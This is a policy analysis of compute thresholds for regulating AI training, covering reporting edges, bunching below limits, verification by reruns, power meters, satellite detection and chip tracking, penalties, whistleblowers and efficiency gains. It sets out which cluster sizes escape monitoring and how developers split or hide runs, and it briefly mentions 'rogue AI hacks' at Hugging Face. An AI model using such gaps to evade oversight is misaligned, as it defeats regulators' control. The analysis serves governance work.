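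Exempting small projects doesn't always help small companies either. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a later study of the 2001 merger reform, associates it with a shift towards deals within the same industry and deals by repeat buyers. A large AI company could likewise benefit from an exemption for small runs, since it can afford more of them than smaller companies can.

Both sides' arguments are weak when a company only has to file a short, confidential report. A form that costs $1,000 won't stop a start-up from growing, and exempting the start-up won't protect it from Google. Heavier duties are harder on a company about to cross the edge for the first time, because it has to hire lawyers and inspectors that its larger rivals already employ.

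A ban would both help and hurt newcomers. No company could pull ahead by spending more on a single run, so newcomers could catch up with anyone else who trained a model from scratch under the limit. But under MIRI's agreement, established companies would keep their older, larger models, and no newcomer could lawfully train one that large. The established companies would hold their lead until better methods allowed a small new model to match a large old one.

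### Making the jump smaller

Starting with a short notice at 10^23 FLOP and leaving the full report until 10^25, as suggested earlier, would also reduce bunching. Suppose the notice costs $1,000, an intermediate report at 10^24 costs $10,000, and the full report costs $60,000. In the worked example, developers would then shrink only runs that are within about 8 to 12% above an edge. If the full report began at 10^23, they would shrink runs of up to 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

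Each extra edge is also another rule that developers can misunderstand. French law counted employees in three different ways for the duties it imposed at 50 employees, and Askenazy and colleagues suspect that some employers thought a duty began at 51. An AI law with several edges should use one counting method for all of them.

A ban can't be gradual in the same way, because a run is either legal or illegal. But the authority can monitor runs more closely as they approach the limit. It might require a full report for runs of 10^23 FLOP or more, a visit from inspectors above 5 × 10^23, and daily compute totals above 9 × 10^23. Developers would still cluster just below the limit of 10^24, but inspectors would be watching the runs most likely to pass it.

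Regulators can also add related activities together. In Chicago Booth's *Big fish eating smaller fish*, Wollmann gives the example of an investment fund that buys a company for $120 million through two vehicles, one of which supplies 75% of the money. The merger rules typically count the vehicles separately, which makes the larger stake worth $90 million. That is below the $110 million threshold at the time, so the government may never hear of the deal, even though its total value exceeds the threshold.

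The European Commission's counting rule already adds together the work on a single model. An AI law could go further by treating companies under common control as one developer, and by counting over a period long enough that a short break doesn't restart the total. By 2015, French law similarly required a firm to set up a works council once it had employed 50 or more people for any 12 months of the previous three years.

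Some arrangements will still fit the letter of the rules. American merger law deals with this by letting officials disregard a structure that companies adopt to avoid giving notice. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) describes how the British construction company Beazer set out to buy the American company Koppers in 1987. Beazer bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just below the $15 million threshold, and formed a partnership with two financial institutions. No partner held half of it. In a similar case, the Justice Department obtained court judgments against the investors.

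A rule of this kind could apply to a developer who divided one project on paper while continuing to run it as a whole, but it shouldn't apply to one who chose a smaller model to stay below the edge. Both avoided a duty on purpose, but the second used less computation, which is what the authority wants under a ban. Officials would therefore need to look at what the developer trained as well as why.

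## Checking reports and finding unreported runs

Checking a report and finding an unreported run are separate problems. Officials can't tell whether a report is true just by reading it, but it gives inspectors a known developer, a known building and a stated number of operations to start from. If a developer never files a report, inspectors may have to search a whole country to find the run.

Nuclear inspectors also treat checking a state's declarations and making sure it has no secret facilities as separate jobs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and international inspectors then measure it and watch the facilities.

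Baker, Kulp and colleagues apply this division to AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They point out that a country set on cheating would choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors could catch 95% of false reports but only 10% of secret data centres, they would have about a 10% chance of catching such a country, and better checks on reports would hardly change that.

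### Checking a declared run

The simplest check is a visit, in which an inspector can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. MIRI's agreement goes further, with continuous monitoring at every declared site using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues note that the United States already stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But chips training a model look the same as chips answering customers' questions, so inspectors also need records of what the chips did.

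*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors estimate a customer's computation from a cloud provider's logs and bills. They would use the same formula, based on chips and running time, that gave 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP for the small company's run on 150 H100s.

A bill shows the chips and the hours but not the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. If the company had reached 50% instead of the planned 25%, it would have used 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what it declared. This uncertainty matters less for enforcing a ban. Even at full speed, 150 chips could perform only 3.8 × 10^23 operations in a month, or 7.7 × 10^23 in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the bill alone proves that the run stayed below 10^24.

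Inspectors can repeat part of the training to check whether the developer trained the model it described. Developers normally save checkpoints during training. An inspector picks a random stretch between two checkpoints, loads the earlier one onto trusted chips, repeats the declared steps with the declared data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If the two agree, the report is probably true for that stretch.

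*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that does this for fine-tuning. The company doing the training records digital fingerprints of its intermediate results. The checker later chooses a block of the computation, confirms that the stored results still match their fingerprints, and recomputes the block in a protected area of a chip.

Rerunning a small sample catches large lies more reliably than small ones. Suppose a developer divides its run into 100 stretches and gives a false account of ten. Inspectors who rerun five at random have a 42% chance of picking at least one false stretch. Rerunning 20 raises the chance to 90%, but takes a fifth of the original run's computation, or about $50,000 for the small company's run.

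The results won't always agree exactly, even when the developer is honest. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a similar check for post-training, notes that the same procedure can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might pass a simple version of the test, and that inspectors would need further tests to prevent this.

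Developers will worry about handing over their code and data for a rerun. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the rerun on a small cluster that the inspectors supply and operate, in a building where the developer controls what goes out. The inspectors could then use the developer's files inside the building and take out little more than a pass or fail result.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips

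Inspectors can confirm the work a developer declared by rerunning it, but to find undeclared work they have to compare the declared work with all the work the site could have done. If a company with 10,000 chips can account for only 80% of their time, the missing 20% is equivalent to 2,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days at the speeds MIRI assumes.

Electrical measurements can help inspectors check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a chip and fitted a model to the pattern of permitted work. The resulting monitor detected all 188 episodes of forbidden training mixed in with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for 10,000 separately monitored chips,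 inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day, so they would have to combine the readings before acting.

A meter for the whole building would be simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that such a meter would detect at least 96% of training runs at a site declared to be running only finished models, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They tested this in simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that power readings alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

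Inspectors can also restrict what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Scher and colleagues point out that an authority could therefore connect chips with slow cables, so their owner could run models for customers but not train them.

Baker and colleagues write that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against a serious opponent. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until the technologies are ready, MIRI would require chips to be switched off wherever inspectors couldn't be sure what the chips were doing.

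Unreported runs are also harder to find in MIRI's middle band because every lawful run there is smaller than the projects Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch. Those projects use thousands of chips for several months, and Baker and colleagues expect smaller ones to get lost in the margin of error. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 35% of peak speed would perform about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is already above MIRI's ceiling.

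A national regulator can check reports more easily than a rival government can, because it can demand records from companies in its own country and punish them for lying. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, California's SB 53 gives public bodies the power to verify what companies disclose about their risks.

### Why a limit on runs needs a limit on clusters

None of these checks works on chips that officials don't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes logging the data that enters and leaves a data centre, but excludes undeclared chips from its scope. A law that limits the size of training runs must therefore also limit how many chips anyone can keep outside monitored sites.

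The two limits are linked because a smaller cluster takes longer to finish the same run. MIRI's agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Scher and colleagues assume the chips use 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, so each performs just under 10^15 operations per second. They call this assumption optimistic but realistic. The table gives the resulting training times and extends their calculation to runs of 10^26 operations.

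| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |

With 16-bit arithmetic at 35% of peak speed, every run would take nearly three times as long.

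The limit of 16 chips protects the ceiling fairly well, because few people would wait two years for a forbidden run to finish. If the limit were 1,000 chips, somebody could pass the ceiling on unmonitored hardware in less than two weeks. An authority can choose the limit based on how long it wants an unmonitored cluster to need to reach the ceiling. For a delay of at least a year, it could ignore clusters of up to 32 chips under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and up to 3,200 under a ceiling of 10^26.

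Finding all the clusters above such a small limit would take a long time. MIRI's agreement gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a monitored site. But under the schedule in its appendix, the largest clusters would be registered on the first day, those of 1,000 chips by day 10, those of 100 by day 100, and those of 16 only in the second year. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters it covers.

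### What officials can see from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well governments could find undeclared sites. They conclude that outside detection mostly works for sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts, and is much weaker for smaller sites.

Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size, while the equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. Small sites are also harder to find in electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 chips.

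Koopmanschap and Barten also used Epoch AI's figures on who owns chips. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a company but had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, partly because it was looking only for large and visible sites. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those are probably doing ordinary work, but a million chips would be enough for a thousand clusters that could each reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

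The figure of 10,000 chips is uncertain because it rests on a single open study, and four missed sites are too few to show where detection fails. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. But the study's sites weren't deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that little research exists on those that are. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Spreading training over many sites makes detection harder still. Scher and colleagues had similarly judged that sites of 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, that sites of 1,000 were uncertain, and that sites of fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

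Even if satellite images don't reveal secret sites, an authority could use them to check a declared construction schedule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two large projects, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. But as Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, so someone would still have to go inside.

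MIRI's agreement allows inspections of suspected sites, but no more than 20 a year in any country. There are thousands of candidate buildings at the smaller sizes, so inspectors could visit only those they already had good information about. The Executive Council must also approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, although refusing would look very suspicious.

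### Tracking chips or searching for sites

Officials cannot enforce MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by searching for sites alone. A cluster of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that outsiders can reliably find, would pass the ceiling in little more than a day. A cluster of 1,000 chips would pass it in under two weeks, and officials might never notice the building. Enforcement therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards, so that officials already know where the chips are.

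Tracking AI chips is plausible because their production depends on a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine essential for making them. Two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips use. MIRI proposes monitoring chips from fabrication to installation, requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moves them, and halting production at any factory where tracking isn't possible.

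Koopmanschap and Barten expect a lower ceiling to weaken tracking less than searching, since inspectors can follow each chip whatever the size of its cluster. But tracking can't account for chips sold before it began. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. This weakness would be worst at the start of an agreement and should then fade, because AI chips typically last only a few years.

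Governments could rely more on finding large sites to enforce a ceiling near 10^26. On MIRI's assumptions, 1,000 chips would take more than three years to reach it and 10,000 would take about four months. A developer running chips at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed would need around 33,000 of them to finish in 100 days, well above the size at which outside detection starts to work. Governments would still want sales records as a second source because it is uncertain how well they could detect deliberately hidden sites. A ceiling of 10^25 is closer to MIRI's case, because 1,000 chips could reach it in about four months.

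Nuclear test bans offer a precedent for choosing a limit that governments can check. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls that negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban in the early 1960s. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections to monitor. A supporter of a high ceiling could argue that a limit governments can enforce is better than a stricter one they can't. But if a run of 10^25 FLOP could produce a superintelligence, a well-enforced ceiling of 10^26 would allow it. Anyone who considers that likely would need a lower ceiling and would have to accept the burden of tracking chips to enforce it.

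### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty F deters a developer who cares only about money if d × F > G, where d is the chance of detection and G is the gain from breaking the rule. The table applies this condition to the invented figures used earlier for the cost of reports and the profit lost by stopping at a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

| Violation | Gain | Penalty needed if detection is 50% likely | If 10% likely | If 1% likely |
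|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not filing a short form | $1,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Not filing a full report | $60,000 | $120,000 | $600,000 | $6 million |
| A banned run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.6 million | $9.2 million | $46 million | $460 million |
| A banned run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $14 billion | $140 billion |

An ordinary fine can enforce a reporting rule even if officials catch only one offender in a hundred. A ban on very large runs needs either a high chance of detection or a fine that few companies could pay. The largest runs are also the easiest to detect. The ban is harder to enforce against runs only a few times larger than a low ceiling, because the chance of detection may be small and a start-up may not have $46 million to lose.

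Deleting the model helps deter developers when detection is likely. In the worked example, the largest run would produce a model worth about $3 billion. If officials had an even chance of finding and deleting it before it earned anything, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, which is more than the gain even without a fine. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss from deletion would be $300 million, and deterring the developer would still take a fine of about $11 billion.

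Financial penalties may not deter someone who expects a superintelligence to bring them unrivalled power, or a government that fears falling behind. MIRI's agreement lets the Executive Council demand extra monitoring, the surrender of chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, it allows countries to sabotage or bomb a site where somebody is trying to build a superintelligence. That threat might deter a government, but it would be dangerous to carry out on doubtful evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a closer investigation and finally a temporary pause. MIRI's agreement gives a country five days to explain itself, but a run on 10,000 chips would pass the ceiling in less time than that.

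### What whistleblowers can add

People who work on a prohibited run may report it even if satellites and meters would have missed it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries. At least 90% were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67% of them, and four received death threats.

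Beri and Baker recommend giving whistleblowers protection from retaliation, a way to report anonymously, and a reward of 10 to 30% of the resulting fine, the share that American financial regulators pay. Such a reward could be worth millions of dollars after a large banned run. It would do little to enforce a reporting rule, because 30% of a $10,000 fine is $3,000, and few people would risk their job for that. MIRI's agreement would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any contract that required them to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues are more hesitant about rewards, which governments might see as paying citizens to betray their own country.

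Beri and Baker drew their sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so it can't show how often people stay silent or how often officials ignore reports. It does suggest that whistleblowers would usually be too slow to stop a training run. Most people in the sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a cluster of 1,000 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Whistleblowers would mainly help by raising the chance of punishment afterwards, which makes a given penalty a stronger deterrent.

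Whistleblowers are also more likely to come from large projects. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. A run on 100 chips might involve only a few people who trust one another. As AI systems do more of the training of other models, fewer people will know about any particular run.

### Whether cheap reporting makes unreported runs easier to spot

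Supporters of a reporting-only policy can argue that a short form helps officials find the runs that matter. If declaring a run takes little time or money, honest developers have little reason to skip it, so an undeclared run is more suspicious.

Suppose cloud records and electricity data point to 400 probable training runs in the middle band, five of them by developers with something to hide. If those five go unreported and 98% of the other 395 file a short form, officials have to investigate 13 undeclared runs to find the five. Now suppose each run instead needs approval that costs millions of dollars, and a fifth of the honest developers go ahead without it. Officials then have to investigate 84 undeclared runs to find the same five. The short form's advantage would shrink if honest developers gave up their runs instead of breaking the law, although losing those runs would also be a drawback.

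The argument works only if officials have other evidence that a run took place. Honest reports from other developers don't reveal a cluster that appears in no cloud provider's records and on no satellite image. The five developers could also file false reports alongside the 387 honest ones, and officials would then have to catch them through audits and reruns. Requiring cloud providers to report large customers separately would help, because officials could compare those reports with the developers' own. Baker and colleagues add that if a provider failed to report a violation it should have noticed, that failure could be evidence that it was involved.

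Low-burden reporting would help most in a country where officials can see who rents large numbers of chips but can't station inspectors at every site. It would add less under MIRI's agreement, which already requires owners to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, whether or not they use it for training.

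## Revising the edges as training becomes more efficient

A developer can also get under an edge lawfully by finding a method that reaches the same capability with less computation. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train today, twice MIRI's ceiling. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could train the model next year with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the middle band. In a little under five years, training it would take less than 10^22 FLOP, and the developer would not have to report the run.

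### How long a band lasts

If methods improve by a factor r each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from the upper edge U to the lower edge L in log(U/L) / log(r) years. MIRI's upper edge is 100 times its lower edge. For several rates of improvement, the table gives the time a capability takes to cross that band, the time until a run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and the ceiling needed after two years to block the same models it blocked at the start.

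| Yearly improvement | Time to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches Grok 4 | Equivalent ceiling after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 9.0 years | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 5 times | 2.9 years | 3.9 years | 4 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 2 years | 2.7 years | 10^22 |

At the threefold rate, leaving the ceiling alone for two years has the same effect as raising it ninefold.

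### Why estimates of the rate differ

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The computation needed for a given capability would therefore fall from the top of MIRI's band to the bottom in less than three years at the fast end of that range and almost eight years at the slow end.

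Measuring efficiency by text prediction leaves out most of what developers do after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements at that stage can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. This is one reason to suspect, as MIRI does, that the true rate is now well above three.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to climb 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI also reports that since the first reasoning models appeared that September, the best score has gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

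Any efficiency rate calculated from those scores is very uncertain, because it depends heavily on how the index responds to reinforcement learning, which nobody has established. Suppose that computation had been growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, so that developers gained the equivalent of 15 times more computation each year. If the score rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold gain, a 90% faster climb means that the yearly gain rose from 15 to 15^1.9, or about 170. With computation still growing fivefold, methods would have to improve 34-fold a year, and the computation needed for a given capability would fall from the top of MIRI's band to the bottom in 16 months. The 34-fold figure is better treated as a sign of the uncertainty than as an estimate.

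The most recent evidence comes from inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Someone at METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. The steep fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss since early 2026 also suggests that efficiency is driving progress, although capability scores have not sped up to match.

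None of these figures directly measures how much less computation a given capability needs. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The rate also depends on what a developer starts with. Reaching a capability for the first time is harder than copying it from a larger model that already has it. A ban would leave existing large models available to copy from but prevent new ones, so progress below the ceiling might be quick at first and then slow.

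### Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that people overestimate how much computation the company uses. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and many took far less. McCandlish also argued, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. For this reason, McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as computation.

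More efficient training is a problem for California's SB 53, because a company that kept every model below 10^26 FLOP would fall entirely outside the law, however capable its models were.

The problem may already have arisen. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not think the July break-in at Hugging Face met SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP. But the law also limits which kinds of incident count, so the FLOP threshold may not be the whole explanation.

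A secret project might need far fewer chips than a treaty's designers assumed. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which would make new algorithms public on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 H100s could train it in about 35 days at the speed MIRI assumes, and 1,000 could do it in just under a year. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is well below the size that outsiders can reliably find.

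Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, was less alarmed. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become three times as efficient. Matching the model would therefore still take 10^26 FLOP, or about four months on 10,000 chips. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that a pause could not last as long. These views are compatible, because monitoring large clusters may still work today even though it will stop working sooner than its supporters had hoped.

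The word "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the Fable and Mythos models are probably among them. The disclosure also covers only released models, while 机器之心 describes three internal ones, dated August, September and November 2026, the last of which scores well above Fable 5.2. McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model, so "far less" could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24. The numerical precision of the arithmetic, which affects the count under MIRI's rules, is also unclear.

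The compute total for one model also reveals little about any larger models used to train it. McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, but nothing in the reports suggests that it includes the training of teacher models. Nesov speculates that one of the smaller Claude models learned partly from a much bigger one. If so, a ban on the bigger run would also have made the smaller model harder to build, and the disclosed figure overstates what a developer could do under a ceiling of 10^26.

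Anthropic's commercial interests in this debate are mixed. The company says that publishing the information is a competitive disadvantage. It also believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower federal threshold it has proposed might bring more of its own models under the rules than theirs.

### Lowering the edges on a schedule

The most predictable remedy is to write a schedule of reductions into the law. A ceiling that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year would be about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Developers could plan around the schedule, and officials wouldn't need to win a new political fight for each reduction.

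If the forecast were wrong, the schedule would set the ceiling too high or too low. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, the ceiling would be 11 times too high after two years. If it improved only twofold a year, the ceiling would by then be less than half the level needed to hold capability constant, and it would block useful models without improving safety.

A falling ceiling also narrows the middle band. If the lower edge stayed at 10^22 FLOP, the band would disappear after 4.2 years. The authority could lower both edges together, but it would soon be asking students and hobbyists for reports. After a little over eight years, the ceiling would reach 10^20 FLOP, the 27-hour run on a single H100 that no authority could police. Scheduled reductions therefore work only for a limited time, which depends on the rate.

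An authority could base the reductions on measurements instead. "Effective compute" is a run's FLOP adjusted for the efficiency of its methods. If today's methods are three times as efficient as those of a reference year, a run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceeds the ceiling. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk than plain FLOP but much harder to measure. Each new method would need its own comparison, and a developer could lower its count by hiding how well the method worked. It seems more practical to estimate the average rate of improvement once a year from the reports in the middle band and move the FLOP limit for everyone.

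### Tying an edge to the largest run

Another way to keep an edge up to date is to define it relative to the largest model so far. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models this kind of threshold and fixed thresholds would each cover by the end of 2028.

| Rule | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 103–306 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 45–148 in total by the end of 2028 |
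| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14–16 new models a year, 2025–2028 (median forecast) |

The fixed thresholds also cover more new models each year than the year before, whereas the relative one gives the authority a fairly steady workload, which is an advantage for an office with a small staff.

But a relative edge rises with the largest training run. With Grok 4 as the record, it would begin at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and could already exclude some of the Claude models that McCandlish described. If somebody then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, even wastefully, the edge would rise to 5 × 10^26, and developers of smaller models would stop reporting although their models had become no safer. The authority would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

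Setting an edge relative to the largest run so far makes no sense for a ceiling, because each new record would permit a larger one. Under an effective ban, the largest lawful run stops growing, so a relative lower edge would stop moving too. As training became more efficient, developers could then reach dangerous capabilities in runs below that edge, just as they could with a fixed one.

### Adding tests of capability

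Regulators can also identify strong models that fall below a FLOP threshold by testing models' capabilities. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its developer used less than 10^25 FLOP to train it, after considering criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

California may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations that would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under them, the state could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature would have to enact the recommendations, and it would then need some way to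 exempt small developers, which a FLOP threshold does automatically.

Tests are a good supplement to a reporting edge, where a late discovery is still useful. They come too late to replace a ban, but their results can justify prohibiting later runs. For example, if a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP gives substantial help with a biological weapon, the authority can secure that model and lower the ceiling below 3 × 10^23 FLOP before other developers use the same training method.

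### Who can change the numbers

All of these remedies except a fixed schedule need somebody with the power to act. Existing laws and drafts give that power to very different bodies.

| Text | Who can change the thresholds | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Its technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | 10^22 and 10^24 remain |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects | 10^25 remains |
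| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department | 10^26 remains |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, by regulation | The original definition remains |

Scher and colleagues want changes to need only a small number of parties, so that they can be made quickly. In an emergency, a change can take effect immediately but lasts only 30 days unless the agreement's ordinary process confirms it. This guards against a technical body that panics, but it also lets one government end an urgent reduction by refusing to confirm it. A developer with a large cluster could wait out the 30 days and then start its run.

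The EU's procedure is slower but has no national veto. The Act requires the Commission to update its threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, and can extend that by another three. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve by about 70% in six months. That delay is tolerable for a reporting threshold but would be more serious for a ban.

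The California Department of Technology can only advise on the definitions in SB 53. By 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, it must recommend whether to update them to keep the law focused on the frontier, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It has to consider federal and international thresholds, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department stopped taking public comments for the first review on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

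An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Legislators removed that power, and a later Assembly analysis describes the Department of Technology as offering guidance to the legislature. The revenue limit rose from $100 million to $500 million over the same period.

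According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill's dollar amounts would have risen automatically with inflation every year from 2026. Its computing thresholds would have changed only if the agency adopted a regulation, even though a FLOP threshold goes out of date much faster than a dollar amount.

### Holding the edges still by restricting research

MIRI would rather slow the improvement in training methods than keep revising the limits to match it. If its restrictions cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, a capability would take almost 18 years to cross the band. Both limits in the agreement could then remain unchanged for much longer.

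In its article on research, the September treaty published by If Anyone Builds It restricts work that would make frontier models more capable or efficient. It also covers approaches to AI beyond machine learning, better AI chips, methods for training on consumer hardware, and methods for training across scattered machines, which would help people avoid the limits on clusters. A new treaty office would sort the work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. The treaty's technical staff can revise these categories as methods change.

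The article has considerable drawbacks. It applies to the efficiency of using AI as well as training it, so it could block a method that only made an existing medical model cheaper to run. Banning publication also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. The treaty's supporters point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violated free speech.

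Enforcement would be hardest at small scale, because researchers can try out many ideas in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which they don't have to report, and share a promising result by email. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other things.

Plan A does nearly the opposite and makes algorithmic advances public. The authority would then know how efficient training had become and could adjust its edges promptly, but anyone with a hidden cluster would also learn of the advances. Publication is the better policy only while hidden clusters are too small for their operators to use those advances. Anthropic's disclosure makes it less likely that the clusters are that small, which strengthens the case for secrecy, even though secrecy is unpleasant for researchers.

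### When it is safe to raise an edge

An edge may also need to rise. Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold if experience showed that the models just above it posed little risk. They add that cheaper chips and better methods bring more small developers over a fixed threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome, and that society may become better at coping with attacks. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, interprets the yearly review in SB 53 mainly as protection against covering more small developers over time. The review could therefore lead California to lower its 10^26 threshold if strong models fall below it, or to raise it if too many companies exceed it.

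A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. After n similar harmless runs, the chance that the next one is dangerous could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 1% after 300 runs. In the earlier cost model, with possible damage of $100 billion, approval was preferable to a ban when the chance was below 1 in 800. Establishing that the chance is this low from experience alone would take 2,400 harmless runs, or about 18 years at 135 a year. Moving from approval to reporting alone would take 30,000 harmless runs.

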